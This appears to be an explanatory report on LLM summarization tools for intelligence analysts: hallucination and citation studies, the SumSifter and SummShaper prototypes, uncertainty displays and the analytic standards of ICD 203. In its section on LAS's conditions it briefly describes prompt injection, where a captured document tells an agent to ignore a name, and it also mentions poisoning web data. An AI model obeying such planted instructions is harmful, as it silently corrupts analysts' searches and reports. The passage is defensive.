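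Using news summaries written by people, researchers first compared vector similarity with an inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. When the software offered one source sentence, the analysts marked 10% of the vector links as refutations and none of the inference model's. When it offered three, the figures were 10% and 7%. The vector links still gave better support overall. Vector similarity is good at finding sentences on the same subject, including ones that disagree.

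Many of the refutations in the news and disaster material came from changes over time, so a refutation often involves no hallucination. For example, Monday's article may report 12 deaths in a flood and Thursday's may report 30, and both may have been right when they were published. A summary that gives 30 is correct, but its citation contradicts it if the software links it to Monday's article.

The team also compared plain GPT-3.5 summaries with GPT-3.5 hybrids. On news, 5.6% of the judgments for hybrids were refutations, compared with 13.3% for plain summaries. On disasters, the figure was 8.9% for both. These comparisons are weak evidence because each method was tested on only 30 sentences per collection and the annotators applied very different standards. Among the three non-specialists who judged the cyber reports, one marked 16 refutations, another marked three and the third marked none.

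A serious error can be as small as one added word. In one hallucination from the cyber summaries, a network compromise that was "likely" in the source became "highly likely" in the hybrid summary. Intelligence customers weigh such words when they make decisions, but a vector comparison would hardly register the change.

A SCADS 2024 project built on this work. The Next Wave reports that refutations were rare, and that requiring more citations reduced hallucinations but could add refutations. This fits the 2023 results, in which the second and third source sentences often dealt with a related topic instead of the statement. The extra citations may still be worth having, because a contradictory passage can alert an analyst to a disagreement between sources that a smooth summary hides. This works only if the display labels the passage as a contradiction, since a display based on similarity alone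 would present it as support.

### Newer models and the prospects for a cure

Another SCADS 2024 project, which evaluated hallucination-detection metrics, found that GPT-4o's summaries were not significantly better than those of models available in 2023. The organizers took this as a possible sign that quality was no longer improving in proportion to the amount of training data. The metrics could also have been too coarse to show an improvement. For example, if a metric doesn't detect wrong dates, a model that gets more dates right won't score higher.

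The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) uses an LLM judge, which is given examples of hallucinations marked by people, to compare models' hallucination rates. The rate was 15.85% for GPT-4o, 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a simulated world in which the correct answers are known. In its computer terminal tests, models that reason before answering hallucinated at rates of 5.9% to 21.0%, and other models at 26.3% to 56.5%. Part of this gap comes from letting the reasoning models produce up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) and the others only 256. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5 recognize when it lacked the information to answer. Three of its four reasoning settings did worse at this than no reasoning.

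The best models showed no progress in avoiding invented software package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, while the best model in a 2024 test had invented 3.59%. That task relies on what a model learned in training, whereas a summarizer has its source available. Neither of these 2026 studies tested summaries, and both appeared in May, before the strongest models of late 2026 were released.

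LAS's researchers wrote that reducing hallucinations would probably take "a fundamental rethinking of how these models are trained", because training includes no measure of truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points to a narrower cause in how models are tested. Most influential tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would earn *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, and would beat abstaining only when *p* was above one half. Developers could change these incentives without replacing the rest of their training methods.

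Better scoring would not remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a mathematical argument that no LLM can match the truth on all possible inputs. If that is right, even completely rethinking training would not eliminate errors. But the argument is about truth in general, and LAS counts a statement as a hallucination only if it is unfaithful to the source. Extractive summarizers already stay faithful to the source without new training.

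The researchers' view looks too pessimistic for summaries, because newer models already hallucinate substantially less and hybrids offer another way to keep a summary close to its source. But even the lowest rate among the models on the FaithJudge poster, 6.26%, means that about one response in 16 contains a hallucination. An analyst who reads dozens of summaries a day would come across several, and nothing in the prose would mark them.

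## Putting the tools in analysts' hands

If nothing in a summary marks its invented statements, an analyst has to check the source to find them. Analysts also need the source because "nothing can be reported without knowing the source of the information", according to *Towards Summarization Attribution for Analysts* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025). SumSifter, a prototype from SCADS 2024, was meant to make checking a summary against its source quick.

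### The SumSifter study

*SummShaper*, a LAS technical report by Harrison, Evans and colleagues, describes SumSifter. The report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the laboratory's. SumSifter numbers every sentence in a source document and prompts an LLM to cite those numbers as it writes the summary. The screen shows the summary on the left and the source on the right. When the analyst clicks a citation, the source scrolls to the cited sentence and a line appears between the two. With an ordinary citation link, which opens a web page, the reader has to search for the passage.

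Five analysts tried the prototype over about a week. Each received five summaries in random order and could comment on each. Harrison and colleagues had planted two false statements in three of the summaries. One was that SCADS would develop an AI that predicts geopolitical events with 90% accuracy. Another was that researchers had to publish their findings in a dedicated SCADS journal.

One analyst liked being able to compare a sentence with its source but found the links distracting, and suggested hiding them until the reader hovers over the text. Another comment was that when a sentence had several sources, it was hard to tell which source supported which part, so checking took longer. Requiring more citations can therefore slow checking. Another complaint was that the summary seemed to leave out a lot. Links can't help much with finding omissions, because each one starts from something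 the summary includes.

The analysts mentioned the planted statements "in many instances", but Harrison and colleagues published no detection rate. Five analysts each had six false statements to catch, 30 in total. The study collected free comments rather than a verdict on every sentence, so an analyst who said nothing about a false statement may have missed it or just not written it down. Even a perfect score would have left some doubt, because analysts who miss one false statement in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

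The authors conclude that interfaces with source links are a suitable way to study hallucination detection, which is a fair reading of the comments. The study could not test the much stronger claim that the links help analysts catch hallucinations, because everyone had them. The planted statements also varied in difficulty. An analyst might doubt the 90% forecasting machine without opening the source, whereas the SCADS journal is plausible enough to need checking.

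### From checking a summary to reshaping it

Harrison and colleagues discussed the prototype with analysts and other experts during the conference and concluded that a summary doesn't have to be a finished text. Analysts may want a summary to save time, refresh their memory or look up a single fact, and each purpose calls for a different one. The team's next prototype, SummShaper, therefore lets the analyst change the summary while reading.

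It works like the formatting toolbar in a word processor. The analyst selects a dense technical paragraph and clicks "Simplify". The software sends the text and the button's stored prompt to an LLM, then adds the result to the summary. Because the software tracks where the text came from, the same button can use one prompt for a source document and another for a summary. Analysts can also store their own prompts. For instance, an analyst reading a machine translation could select a doubtful passage and have the LLM draft a request for an expert translator, including the passage, its source and the analyst's comments.

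The menu saves analysts from writing a new prompt each time, but every click produces new text that may contain errors. Checking that text may also be harder than in SumSifter, whose citations pointed to individual sentences. SummShaper handles several documents at once, and a sentence in its overall summary points only to a document.

Harrison and colleagues call SummShaper a design prototype for future studies, and they did not run a trial of it. In the prototype that the technical report describes, the analyst states the goal by choosing from the menu. The project aimed to build a system that infers goals from the user's behaviour and tailors summaries to them, and The Next Wave describes SummShaper as such a system.

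### What analysts remember and how hard they are working

Even an accurate summary can leave an analyst knowing less than the full text would. *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025), a feasibility study published by LAS, examined what analysts remembered of texts a day after reading them. The researchers hoped to use these memories to score summaries, reasoning that a good summary keeps what a professional reader would remember. The memories resembled automatic summaries, but the researchers thought the method needed changes before it could rank summaries.

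The study's other comparison, between full texts and summaries, matters more for daily use. Analysts who had read a full text recalled more of its details, while material from summaries more often appeared in broad statements about several documents. This is hardly surprising, since summaries contain fewer details. But a detail that seems minor can become important when a later report mentions the same name, and an analyst who read only the summary may not make the connection.

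Another SCADS 2024 team studied how biases appear during mentally demanding tasks, including confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing belief) and recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest information). The Next Wave reports no results from that study. A different team found that tiny mouse movements correlate well with high mental demand. Software could in principle use them to detect when a task has become too hard, with no sensors attached to the analyst, although the journal gives no figures for how reliable the signal is. A third team used eye-tracking to compare expert and novice users of a daily-report prototype, so that designers could draw novices' attention to what matters.

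### Bringing analysts into the design

Friction between developers and users isn't limited to LLMs. In NC State's *Sight Unseen, Students Design UX for Intelligence Analysts*, a member of LAS says that designers of the tools analysts use every day often don't take user experience into account. One response was a scheme called Analyst-in-Residence, which brought the three analysts to SCADS in 2024. A week-long visit let developers show an analyst a half-finished tool and watch what went wrong, which they couldn't do during a talk about an analyst's day. The organizers also brought in technical experts halfway through the summer to criticize every project while there was still time to change it. Three analysts can catch obvious mistakes but are too few to represent a workforce with varied specialties and experience.

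LAS has also worked with designers at NC State on how to show that part of a summary is doubtful. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, by Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, presents eight visual conventions for this and four prototype interfaces. "Trust calibration" means getting users to rely on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. According to *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries*, a designer's account of the project, the team drew about 150 candidates, and analysts preferred simple ones, such as striking through rejected content or making the text of a weak claim more transparent.

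The designers and LAS staff separated uncertainty in the intelligence from uncertainty that the LLM introduces. Suppose an intercepted speaker says that a minister "may travel on Tuesday", and the summary repeats this. The summary is accurate even though the trip is uncertain. If the software fades the sentence to show uncertainty, the analyst can't tell whether to doubt the speaker or the LLM. Such marking also requires a reliable estimate of where the LLM has gone wrong, and current hallucination detectors give only a rough one.

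It is also unclear what analysts would do with the information. A warning might make a careful analyst check a sentence, while a hurried analyst might skip the sentence instead. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a planned study of how analysts interpret and use a model's uncertainty.

### One report for several audiences

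In 2026 Helen Armstrong's design students worked on tiered reporting, in which analysts adapt intelligence for readers with different security clearances, expertise and need to know. An official with a high clearance might receive a full account, while a foreign police force might receive only the warning it has to act on. In *Designing the Future of Intelligence*, Armstrong describes the work as painstaking and high-stakes. The students set out to automate much of it while keeping analysts in charge.

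An analyst reviews the text as it moves from one tier to the next. The interface is supposed to show the AI's recommendations and flag any changes it has made, so that the analyst can decide whether the new version is safe to send. The students also looked for ways to keep analysts deliberating when most of the process is automatic, and to explain the AI's limits to people with different amounts of experience. They produced four concepts, called ARC, Merlin, LogIQ and Infinity Canvas, none of which exists as working software.

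Tiered reporting is a harder test of an LLM than summarizing, because a sentence can be faithful to the source and still be the wrong one to send. Suppose a report says that an aide to a foreign minister described a private meeting. Deleting the aide's name is not enough if only two aides were in the room. An analyst shown a list of deletions might not notice that the remaining details still identify the person. A useful interface would therefore have to draw attention to what the AI kept as well as what it removed. Wrongly keeping a detail is also worse than wrongly removing one, because an analyst can restore a missing detail but can't take back one that has reached the wrong reader.

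### LAS's conditions and the ninth week

LAS set out its conditions for adoption in its account of the 2026 conference, which NC State republished. Tools are useful to analysts only if they work on the "high side", the government's classified networks, where computing resources are limited. Researchers must also evaluate the security and governance risks of agents. LAS says the systems "will not replace human judgment", but it expects them to become reliable partners that make their own decisions.

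Limited computing power is a reason against using the most elaborate designs. The 2025 agents' answers contain more facts, but that may not justify using much more computing power on a network where many analysts share the same machines.

LAS's account doesn't list the security risks, but an article on AI security in The Next Wave warns that attackers could plant inaccurate material on the public web for LLMs to learn from. The danger is more direct with agents, because they read material that adversaries wrote and can act on it. For example, a captured document could contain an instruction telling the LLM to ignore a certain name. A summarizer that followed the instruction would produce one bad summary, while an agent might also drop the name from all its later searches.

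The condition about human judgment is the hardest to test. An analyst who approves every suggestion is formally in charge but contributes nothing. Measuring how often analysts catch planted errors under realistic time pressure would show whether their review is useful, and the SumSifter study could have begun to measure this.

LAS has tried some of its research on government systems. After the eight-week SCADS 2024 conference, a group of researchers with security clearances stayed a ninth week to try to apply the summer's results to existing infrastructure. The Next Wave says that they "successfully demonstrated operational outcomes" in every focus area, and that many of the details are classified.

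This is evidence that at least some of the work could move beyond public data within a week, but outsiders can't tell how much more it shows. An "operational outcome" could mean that a summarizer ran on a classified network without crashing, or that an analyst found something important with it. The public account omits which tools the group tried, how many failed, and how they compared with the way analysts already worked. It also comes from a favourable review of the conference. The claim may still be true, but it is no substitute for a published trial.

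### The standards a finished report must meet

Analysts' reports must follow rules that predate ChatGPT. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, including ones on sourcing, uncertainty, alternative explanations, clear argument and accuracy.

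The directive doesn't mention AI, and it applies to analytic products, not software. An LLM that an analyst uses to sort the morning's messages doesn't have to comply with it. But if the LLM's output shapes a report, the analyst and the agency are responsible for that report.

Source links meet only part of the sourcing standard. The directive also calls for analysts to describe each source's quality and credibility, including its age, its access to the information, its possible bias and the chance that it is part of a deception. An analyst can follow a link to the sentence "The general has resigned" without learning that the writer heard it third-hand. Analysts should also identify the methods behind their judgments, which could reasonably include an LLM that helped form them.

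The rules on uncertainty are unusually exact. When analysts express likelihood in words in a report, they must use one of two sets of terms, in which each term corresponds to a range of probabilities.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
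| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges show how much changing one word can distort an estimate. In a summary at SCADS 2023, an LLM replaced "likely" with "highly likely", which is not a permitted term. A reader would probably take it to mean "very likely", which moves the estimate from 55–80% to 80–95%.

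A summary can also break the directive's rules without adding anything to the original. The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in a judgment, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. Suppose an analyst writes, "The strike will probably end this week. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." An LLM might shorten this to "We have low confidence that the strike will probably end this week." Every part of the new sentence comes from the original, so it contains no hallucination in LAS's sense, but it breaks the rule and leaves the reader unsure how likely the strike is to end.

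Another standard requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. If a report says that troops are exercising near a border and that the analyst believes the exercise is cover for an invasion, a summary that merges the two statements presents the belief as fact. Simple software could check for forbidden terms and combinations, but detecting this error takes a reader who understands the argument.

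How to check whether an LLM complies with analytic tradecraft standards is still an open question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force intelligence unit, notes that LLMs can give different answers to identical inputs and can invent sources, and that a human analyst who behaved this way would not be trusted. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* also asks how to verify compliance and lists related work, including a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith. He found that ChatGPT agreed with a human team's classification of political objectives in past wars 60% of the time, and DeepSeek 53%. The disagreements are not necessarily all model errors, since two human teams might also disagree. Newer models may do better.

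The directive requires each agency to evaluate its products regularly against the standards. The agencies could start by using the same evaluations to score reports written with and without an LLM, ideally without telling the reviewers which reports used one.

### How much caution is too much

The directive's demand for timely analysis is an argument for using AI, and some outsiders think the agencies have been too slow to adopt it. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) grew out of workshops that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, held with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It concedes that concerns about technical limits and unclear rules were "well-founded at present", but criticizes managers for responding to them by banning generative AI or confining it to "narrow uses" such as summarizing documents. SCSP wanted managers to plan for what the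 models would be able to do in three to five years, and to automate parts of the work, from research to editorial review.

Much of LAS's public work up to 2024 used the models in that narrow way. SCSP's forecast that they would soon do far more has held up well. By the summer of 2026, LAS was building agents, and one of its researchers told the conference that AI had written entire software packages that year. Even with more capable models, analysts still need to know where a statement came from.

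There is a case for more caution even when an LLM makes no mistakes. An LLM that proposes hypotheses or drafts an argument influences which questions the analyst thinks about, and so becomes something like a co-author. If it suggests three explanations for a troop movement, the analyst may weigh those three carefully and never think of a fourth, and checking every citation wouldn't reveal the omission. If many analysts use the same model, they may all overlook the same explanation, and their agreement will then look like independent support. Junior analysts could also miss out on the debates with colleagues through which they learn to judge evidence.

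SCSP, by contrast, warns that analysts can become attached to an established view, and suggests that an LLM could search for contrary evidence or run through alternatives they have no time to consider. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on when the analyst consults the LLM. An analyst who writes down several explanations first can still use the LLM's suggestions and is less likely to be led by them. Practitioners at SCSP's workshops also warned that a filter that kept only the most relevant items would deprive analysts of the loosely related reading from which they build expertise. The memory study's finding about lost details gives that concern some support.

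The disagreement is sharpest over findings that no person can verify, such as a pattern across millions of records. SCSP suggests treating the AI as a source in such cases and judging it by its past performance, with spot checks and corroboration from other sources. This is more sensible than ignoring the pattern or accepting it on trust, but the comparison with a human source has limits. A developer can replace a model overnight, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one. Analysts also risk counting the same evidence twice, because an LLM's finding may rest on a report they have already read, even if the two look different.

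A record of the prompts and of what the LLM contributed would let a reviewer catch that kind of double counting. It would not show what the analyst would have concluded without the LLM. To find that out, an agency could give two groups of analysts the same raw material, let only one group use an LLM, and compare the explanations each group considered and the one it chose.
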